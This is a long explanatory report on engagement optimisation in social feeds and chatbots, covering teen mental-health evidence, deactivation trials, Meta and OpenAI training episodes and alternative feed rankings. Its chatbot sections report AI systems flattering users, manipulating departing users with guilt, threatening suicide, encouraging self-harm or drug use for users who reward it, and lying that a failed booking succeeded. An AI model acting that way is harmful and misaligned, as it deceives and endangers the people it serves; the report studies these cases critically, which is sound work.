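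The inquest is unusual because it examined both what one child saw and what happened to her. An inquest establishes how one person died, so it cannot show how often such cases occur. The published figures also do not show how many of the 2,100 posts Instagram recommended and how many Molly found herself. Still, the coroner had records that researchers rarely get. David Babbs, who campaigns for safer platforms, argues that the coroner might have been unable to reach his conclusion if the companies had avoided disclosing them.

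In October 2022 the coroner sent recommendations to Meta, Pinterest, Twitter, Snapchat and the British government. He asked them to consider separate platforms for adults and children and to review how they use algorithms to supply content, according to ITV's *Social media firms should separate content for adults and children* (2022).

### When Facebook came to college

Young Americans' mental health has worsened. The number of people aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Social media spread over the same period, but much else changed too, so the timing alone does not show that social media caused the rise.

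Facebook's early history provides a better test. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other colleges at different times, and admitted the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with a large national survey of students' health.

They compared changes at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that had not. Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 28% at a college that gets Facebook and from 25% to 26% at one that doesn't. Judging by the second college, the share would have risen by one point anyway, so the method attributes the other two points to Facebook. This works only if the two colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the researchers checked that assumption in several ways.

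Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is equivalent to the number of students with depression rising from 25 to about 27 in every hundred, and is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The effects were strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics made them most prone to mental illness. Diagnoses of depression and use of antidepressants also rose in that group.

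Braghieri and colleagues think the main cause was unflattering comparison with other students. The harm was greater among students who lived off campus, were poorer or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank.

However, Facebook had no news feed in those years, so no algorithm ranked posts for these students. The study is among the best evidence that social media can harm young people's mental health, and it shows that this can happen without engagement ranking. Ranking might make comparison worse, for instance by favouring the most glamorous photographs because they get the most likes, but the study could not test this.

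### What happens when people leave

Other researchers have paid people to stop using social media and then asked how they felt. The largest such trial took place in the weeks before the 2020 American election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to leave the service for six weeks, and the rest $25 to leave for only the first week.

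People who give up Facebook for a study may report feeling better because they think they should. Having both groups leave for a while was a useful precaution against this.

The table gives the improvement in emotional state or well-being, in standard deviations. The 2018 result comes from *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019). The surveys differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

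| Change | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | 0.09 |
| Using social media 56 minutes a day less, 2020 | 0.09 |
| Leaving Facebook for five extra weeks, 2020 | 0.060 |
| Leaving Instagram for five extra weeks, 2020 | 0.041 |
| Leaving Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 only | 0.111 |

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to just above the 52nd. That is about 22% of the effect of the average psychological treatment, and the Instagram effect is about 15% of it. The Instagram result is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they tested.

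The larger effect on young women matches the common fear about Instagram. But the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and some subgroup in a large study will usually show a striking result by chance. There is a good reason to expect this result, and it has stronger statistical support than most subgroup findings, so it is worth testing in a trial designed for that purpose.

People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The trial therefore compared Instagram with its substitutes. If Instagram and TikTok were equally harmful, the trial would find no effect from switching between them. People who left Facebook, however, spent about 9 more minutes a day offline.

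### Meta's own research

The documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 included Instagram's studies of teenagers, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported on that September. An internal slide from 2019 read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure referred only to girls who already had such issues. Meta replied that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse.

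Both statements can be true, but neither establishes what Instagram caused, because the survey asked girls to judge its effect on themselves and nobody can observe how they would have felt without it. The finding on body image is consistent with the evidence about social comparison from American colleges. Staff also warned that Instagram's Explore page, where an algorithm chooses the content, could lead users deep into harmful material. This warning is more directly about the recommender than the survey is.

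Court filings made public in November 2025 describe another internal study, Project Mercury. According to the filings, Meta found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves with others less. The plaintiffs say that Meta then ended the project and withheld the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, and staff had suggested internally that bad press about the company had influenced the participants' answers.

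That objection is reasonable, since participants knew what they had given up. But independent trials have found effects in the same direction, including the one in which both groups left. The filings lack the detail needed to compare the sizes of the effects. Grasso (2026) reports in *What to know about Meta trial over youth mental health* that California's attorney general has accused Meta of lying to the public about what it knew. Meta's honesty about its research is a separate question from how much harm its apps cause.

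### Small averages and uneven effects

Much of the research on this subject is weak, as sceptics say. Most studies compare heavy and light users in surveys, but unhappy teenagers may use their phones more because they are unhappy. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, criticises such surveys for "hopeless confounding" and identifies the college study as one of the few with a better design. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to their own data, the results differed from those of their experiment, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other.

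The better studies find harm, but the average effect is small. Under strong assumptions, Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, which would leave most of the rise to other causes. Social media also has benefits for young people, such as contact with people like themselves whom they could not meet locally.

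People who worry more about social media reply that averages can hide serious harm to a minority. An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone who left Facebook felt very slightly better, or that one person in twenty improved by 1.2 standard deviations, a very large change, and the rest did not change. Small average effects also add up across a population. Two extra cases of depression per hundred students is 20,000 in a million.

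The evidence for such a vulnerable minority is mixed. The 2018 trial found larger benefits among people who were unhappier to begin with. The much larger 2020 trial found no clear difference between happier and unhappier people, or between heavier and lighter users. The college study found the greatest harm among students already prone to mental illness. None of the three studies included children, who may be more vulnerable than adults or may respond differently.

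Trials in which individuals leave a platform may also understate the harm to a whole generation, because in the product market trap described earlier, a person who leaves while others stay loses something. The college study avoids this problem because Facebook reached whole campuses at once, but its estimate is not much larger than those from the trials.

### Social media or its ranking?

Of the studies in this section, only the tests with TikTok accounts isolate what a recommender does. They recorded which videos it showed but did not measure how those videos affected anyone. The trials that paid people to leave removed friends' messages, photographs, comments and notifications along with the ranking, so the loss of any of these could explain the improvement. The limits and payments in *Digital Addiction* changed how long people used the apps without changing what the apps showed them.

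The 2020 trial of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram isolated the effect of ranking and showed that ranking increases use. But its participants were adults, and its other results described earlier concern politics. Finding out whether the extra use is compulsive or harms teenagers would require a similar trial with teenagers that also recorded their sleep, their mood and whether they had meant to stop sooner.

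Such a trial would have to compare several kinds of feed. A chronological feed could help a teenager if the algorithm keeps recommending videos about self-harm, but it might not help if the teenager's friends are posting them.

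## Do chatbots and AI-generated content face the same incentive?

A recommender system chooses among existing items, while a chatbot generates each reply. The company behind a chatbot can still record whether users respond, how long they stay and whether they return the next day, so it can optimise for engagement much as a feed's operator can. These records are even harder to interpret than viewing times, because a long conversation may mean that the user enjoyed it or that the chatbot took several attempts to answer a simple question.

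Developers can train a chatbot to keep users engaged. After training a language model on a large body of text, they usually train it further with a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. Most reward models learn from people's ratings, but they can also learn from whether users kept chatting. A company that ignores engagement in training can still use A/B tests to pick the version that brings the most people back.

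A company can also try to hold users' attention through product design, such as by giving the chatbot a name and a face, sending notifications, or having it end each reply with an offer to do more. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that a relationship with a chatbot also has no natural end. They hypothesise that this could harm users, but leave it for others to test.

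### Training a chatbot on whether people reply

Chai, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, is an early and unusually explicit example of this incentive. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on its users' behaviour. The software labelled a past reply 1 if the user went on talking and 0 if the conversation ended there, so nobody had to judge the reply's quality. When a user sent a new message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest.

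Adding a reward model lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% in Chai's thirty-day test on new users. Chai compared a chatbot that had no reward model with three versions that each used a different one. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for a different one, and the third predicted both.

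| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% rise means about 13 are.

The reward model that produced the longest conversations improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, while the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could be chance. Replies that prolong a conversation may differ from those that make someone want to return next month. But retention still measures use, and the test didn't establish whether the people who returned were better off.

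### Two experiments at Meta

Meta has published results for its general assistant, Meta AI, as well as for the characters that users create on its apps. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the hearts that users can attach to replies as its training signal. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

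Researchers trained three versions of an assistant. The weights on helpfulness and safety were the same in all three, but the weight on predicted hearts from users was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the one with none, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the middle version.

The chatbot also started to say goodbye for no reason. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart as a conversation closes, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Training on this sign of approval made the assistant tend to end conversations, while Chai's training on users' replies had the opposite effect. How engagement optimisation changes a chatbot therefore depends heavily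 on which behaviour the company rewards.

Meta pursued engagement directly when developing its chatbot characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers measured the breadth of engagement by how regularly people used the characters, and its depth by the amount of use among active users. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the main reward model was trained on those rankings. The researchers also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would answer within ten minutes.

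Meta ran seven-day A/B tests comparing each of the eight versions it released to the public with the previous one. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different versions. Nie and colleagues also trained the model to choose when to send a picture, and report that pictures contributed significantly to engagement.

The one version that failed had been optimised too hard against the reward model. The reward model rated its replies above its predecessor's 71% of the time, yet in the live test depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The new version had learned to raise its reward-model score in ways that did not please users. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

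Some of the gains may reflect a better product. Over the same period, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and users presumably enjoy getting the character they asked for. As with feeds, a seven-day engagement test can't distinguish between use that rises because the product is better and use that rises because it is more compulsive.

Few companies publish this much. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, as of 2026, the basic trade-offs of training a chatbot's personality were still unknown. It argues that people need to understand these trade-offs to know how companies change models to maximise engagement.

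### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users more than is warranted. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

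OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

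Adding a signal can reverse which of two replies is preferred. As a simplified example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply wins on the main signal alone, but the flattering one wins once ratings have more than half the weight of the main signal.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, which tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the evaluation and A/B test results. An A/B test of what users like is poorly suited to detecting flattery because users tend to like being flattered.

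OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the previous version. It promised to block future launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or personality issues, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

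Neither post mentions training on conversation length or return visits, so the episode is evidence about optimising for approval, the chatbot's equivalent of likes, rather than for time spent.

### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied what could go wrong with training on users' ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models simulating users.

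In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. They rated the chatbot well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage the harmful behaviour.

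Most real people would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice.

A hypothetical example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose that, among 1,000 users, encouraging drug use raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 50 percentage points for 20 of them and lowers it by 50 points for the other 980. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would gain 10 thumbs-ups and lose 490. A chatbot that encouraged only the 20 would gain 10 and lose none, so training favours this targeting however small the group is, provided the model sees enough examples to learn to tell the groups apart.

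The harm was also hard to detect, because standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not include the cues that set off the bad behaviour. The trained models mostly scored no worse than before on them. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data helped little. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in the booking experiment it led the chatbot to stop lying about the ticket and instead try to talk users out of their trips.

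Like the simulated news readers described earlier, these users behaved as the researchers had programmed them to. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit people who reward harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many such people use real chatbots. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports misaligned behaviour in models that competed for simulated audiences. None of these studies repeated the experiment on users of a working chatbot, which Williams and colleagues thought would be costly and possibly unethical.

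### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the app a sign that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps responded. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional pressure, such as guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or role-played physical restraint.

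They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five was 37.4%. They didn't find it in any replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support well-being.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. The contrast with Flourish fits that conclusion, but the audit can't show that any company intended the pressure. It could also come from the fiction and role-play that language models learn from, where clingy characters are common, or from users, who write many of the characters on these apps. Chai, which had openly trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, had the lowest rate of such pressure among the five commercial apps.

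To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
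| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer before they leave | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that they are leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. A message log would still count a reply like "You can't stop me" as engagement.

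The extra time was at most about 80 seconds, and the participants were paid to talk to a companion they had not used before. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. A company might keep these replies if it judged its chatbot by session length, but might remove them if it measured retention over several months.

Real users have described stronger pressure over longer periods. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. Some started sexual conversations the user did not want, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking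 up.

Chen and Hiniker attribute this behaviour to companies that profit when users invest in the relationship. The chats are good evidence of what the companions wrote, but not of whether it came from a commercial decision, a reward model or imitation of troubled human relationships. The researchers recruited through online forums and approached people who had already posted about their companions, so the sample is weak evidence of how common such experiences are.

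### Conversations that reinforced delusions

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify all 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm in connection with a chatbot. They obtained some of the logs through a support group.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. When users revealed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. In a small number of cases, the chatbots encouraged self-harm.

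Conversations tended to last much longer after either the user or the chatbot had expressed romantic interest or friendship. This could happen because a system trained to prolong conversations learned to express affection, or because people who are already absorbed in a conversation become affectionate. Moore and colleagues leave both explanations open.

The researchers included only logs that contained signs of delusion, so the percentages describe severe cases, not ordinary use. They had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without harm. If 80% of the messages in ordinary conversations are also sycophantic by the same measure, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm. The AI model's labels agreed only moderately with the researchers' own, though about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

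### Sycophancy and contact with other people

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of flattery from the traits of the people who seek it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five such experiments, with 3,075 participants in total. In the longest, 1,364 Americans were split into four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. The AI affirmed the views of one group, challenged those of another and stayed neutral with the third. The fourth group used no AI.

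People who used the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. They did not spend less time with others, but they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. The researchers suggest that being easily understood by an AI makes other people seem like harder work by comparison. Their analysis supports this, but they treated social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated.

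In another of the experiments, 500 people talked to all three kinds of AI without knowing which was which, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that released whichever version people preferred in this test would release the sycophantic one, even if nobody there wanted a flattering chatbot. In the three-week trial, that version reduced users' satisfaction with other people.

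Many users notice flattery and dislike it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. People complained about empty praise, tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad ideas and wrote instructions to make it more critical. But some who were isolated or coping with trauma wanted its affirmation and said it helped them.

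Some people who use chatbots for emotional support may otherwise have no help. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general chatbots this way, several of whom had lost or given up therapy because of its cost. They valued being able to get support at any hour without burdening their friends. They also described becoming dependent and hearing only their own side of an argument, and some kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks. The title implies that engagement optimisation is the cause, but interviews with users can't establish how companies trained the models.

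### Is engagement really to blame?

A company could produce a sycophantic chatbot without ever measuring engagement. In ordinary training, paid raters compare two replies and pick the better one. If they slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call sycophancy a predictable result of this method, because raters judge a reply at once and never learn whether the advice worked. They also think commercial goals such as retention add to the pressure. If they are right, a company's chatbot would still flatter users after the company stopped tracking time spent, and the company would need to find later signals, such as whether users regret a decision.

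Many people also use chatbots for work. A programmer who pays for an assistant wants working code, and would probably cancel if it drew out the job with friendly conversation. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do, but that it also tracks whether they return each day, week or month. Return visits are a reasonable sign that a tool is useful, but they also measure engagement, and someone dependent on a chatbot returns every day too.

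### What an extra reply earns

A feed can show one more post at almost no cost, but a chatbot needs computing power for every reply. Suppose a reply costs half a cent. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 200 messages costs the company $1, while one who sends 4,000 uses up the entire fee. The company wants both to keep subscribing, but it earns less from each of them with every extra message they send.

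Adverts can reverse this. If the company shows free users an advert worth two cents after every fifth reply, it earns 0.4 cents a reply and still loses money on each one. If it shows one after every third, it earns about 0.67 cents, and longer conversations become profitable. Cheaper computing has the same effect, so the incentive to prolong conversations may grow even if the company shows no more adverts than before.

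Companion apps were already combining several sources of income in 2025. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried adverts when De Freitas and colleagues audited them, and every app they audited except Flourish sold premium extras. An app that sells extras can profit from attachment in a way that one with a flat subscription does not, because a devoted user may keep buying.

Companies that run general chatbots have taken different approaches to advertising. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription, and said that it did not optimise for time spent. The same month, Anthropic said it would keep its chatbot, Claude, free of adverts, partly because adverts would give the company a reason to optimise for engagement. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose which adverts and posts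 to show them on its other services. Meta can therefore make money from a conversation that contains no adverts, because the conversation reveals what the person might buy.

These promises are hard for outsiders to check, and a company that makes a promise about time spent can still choose between versions of its product based on how many people return.

### Feeds of generated video

In September 2025 Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed of AI-generated video. Meta's feed, Vibes, was part of its Meta AI app, and OpenAI's, Sora, was a separate app in which people could put themselves and consenting friends into short clips. In both, users typed a description, a model made the video and a recommender determined who saw it.

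OpenAI presented Sora as a departure from existing feeds. It said it was not optimising for time spent, would favour people the user knew and videos likely to inspire new ones, and would periodically ask users about their well-being. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that unless most users felt after six months that Sora had improved their lives, OpenAI would change the service, or close it if necessary. In March 2026, before six months had passed, OpenAI announced that it was shutting the app down. Press reports linked the decision to the cost of computing and a shift towards business products, so the closure is weak evidence about whether a feed run on those principles can last. Meta kept Vibes running and began testing it as a separate app in early 2026.

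Both services still depended on people to think of the videos, just as AI-generated music depends on people to upload it. A larger change would come if the system itself made videos to suit each viewer. A recommender can only choose from existing posts, and creators take weeks or months to learn what the ranking rewards. A generator could try a variation, record when the viewer swiped away and make another within minutes. In the simulations of preference shift described earlier, the recommender could only use existing articles to change people's tastes, whereas a generator could write new ones for each step of the shift.

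Chai's chatbot already worked this way on a small scale: it wrote four replies and showed the one rated most likely to get an answer. If the scores of possible items follow a bell curve, the best of four is on average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each further gain requires many more attempts, and video is much more expensive to generate than text. The scores are only predictions, and when Meta optimised its character model too far for them, engagement fell. A video generator could fail in the same way by making clips that its reward model rates highly but viewers find repetitive.

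Personal videos would also be harder for outsiders to study. Researchers have audited YouTube and TikTok by collecting videos that many people could see and checking who made them and how many views they had. If each viewer gets clips that nobody else sees, researchers would need people to hand over their own records, as the 19 chatbot users did.

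## Can a feed be ranked differently and keep its audience?

A chronological feed, the best-known alternative to engagement ranking, loses part of the audience. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Showing the newest posts first also rewards accounts that post constantly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's working group therefore calls the choice between chronological feeds and today's default feeds a false one.

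Cunningham and colleagues wrote their paper after an eight-hour private workshop in which 18 people discussed what companies know about alternatives to engagement ranking. The group included people from seven large platforms, universities and a research institute, and former employees of an eighth platform. The paper supports the group's conclusions with published research, company statements and leaked documents where these exist. The participants already worked on such alternatives, so they may have been more hopeful about them than their colleagues were.

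Large platforms already use some of these alternatives. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. People with long experience of large platforms make a similar point in Lawfare. But Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, told Hendrix that engagement still counts for most of the ranking there. In practice, platforms have to decide what else to include in the ranking score and how much weight to give it.

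### Predicting what people would say about a post

A company can ask a random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict how any user would answer about any post, in the same way that models predict likes. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

In the example from the first section, X's August 2026 weights gave a friend's kitchen photograph a score of 0.10 and a provocative political remark 0.165. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the viewer would call the photograph worth their time, and a 30% chance for the remark. If that prediction has a weight of 0.25, the photograph scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and the remark 0.165 + 0.075 = 0.24, so the photograph now comes first.

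Predictions of how users will answer surveys are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. The wording of the surveys also matters. Most people give four or five out of five to almost anything, so YouTube offered mostly flattering options, up to "absolutely outstanding". Even rough predictions can change a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

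In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, describe a newer way to rank videos using survey answers. They asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. A model trained on these answers then predicted the chance of a positive answer. Videos with a predicted chance above 76% got a fixed bonus in the ranking, those below 38% lost points, and the rest kept their scores. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by about 1.4%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

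The change therefore did the company no short-term harm, but the survey question is about future use. Adding people's answers to a model that predicted who would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve it. Bakhshi and colleagues see this as a strength of their question, but a company that picks survey questions by how well they predict return visits may reject the ones that best reflect users' own interests. The researchers accept that their results don't establish any long-term value to users.

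### Early losses and later gains

A quality score rates a post regardless of who will see it, for example by marking it as clickbait, spam or unoriginal. Paid raters usually score some examples, and a model learns from these to score the rest. Workshop participants often found that low-quality posts got more engagement, so ranking them lower tends to reduce use at first.

The loss of engagement does not always last. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or "tabloid-style", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Facebook ran the opposite test by removing many of the quality scores from some users' feeds. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

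A typical two-week A/B test would have led both companies to the wrong decision. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends long-term holdouts, which would avoid this mistake. Its working group also wants companies to publish the results and let independent auditors check them. Iyer told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade managers to accept worse figures now for a benefit two years away.

These examples are encouraging, but they mostly concern material that few people defend. The scores that made the most difference in Facebook's test were for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show adverts. The test doesn't show that a company would also gain users by ranking angry political posts lower.

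Users who stay don't necessarily feel better. Facebook compared people who had its 2018 "meaningful social interaction" ranking with a group it kept on the old ranking for six months. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes rarely move such broad measures by more than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. One published change to YouTube's recommender aimed more narrowly to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

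### Posts that both sides value

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on both sides of a divide value. Suppose an average Democrat would give one post 5 out of 5 and an average Republican would give it 2, while both would give a second post 3. The first post has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. A bridging system can instead rank each post by the lower of its two scores, which puts the second post ahead by 3 to 2.

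X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, favours notes that get support from people who usually disagree. Twitter's researchers found that readers rated such notes as more helpful. In 2020 Facebook found that comments drawing engagement from people with different politics were more respectful and less likely to involve bullying.

Bridging can still use engagement data, such as likes from readers who wouldn't be expected to like a post. But it changes what creators have to do to succeed, because a post that delights one party and enrages the other scores poorly on bridging even if it gets many replies.

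### Ten days with less hostility on X

Language models can now classify the text of posts quickly enough to reorder a feed as it loads, so researchers can test new rankings without the platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test on X with 1,256 volunteers. The researchers' software identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and for ten days it showed some volunteers more of these posts and others fewer.

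The researchers measured affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiment reduced polarisation by the equivalent of 2.1 degrees. Seeing more of the hostile posts made people sadder and angrier straight away.

The earlier trials on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation, but they changed the feed in blunter ways, such as removing all reshared posts. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to turn people against each other. Their ten-day trial was too short to tell whether the effect would last, or whether X would lose users.

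### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test, on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension sent the first few dozen posts of each feed to their server, which changed the selection or order before the user saw the feed. The researchers randomly assigned the 9,386 participants to one of the five methods or to a comparison group, whose feeds went through the same server unchanged so that everyone had the same delay.

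Two of the rankers only reordered posts and comments. Both used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the study, to find signs of compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Both moved posts with these signs up, and one also moved posts with insults or moral outrage down. Posts moved an average of about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

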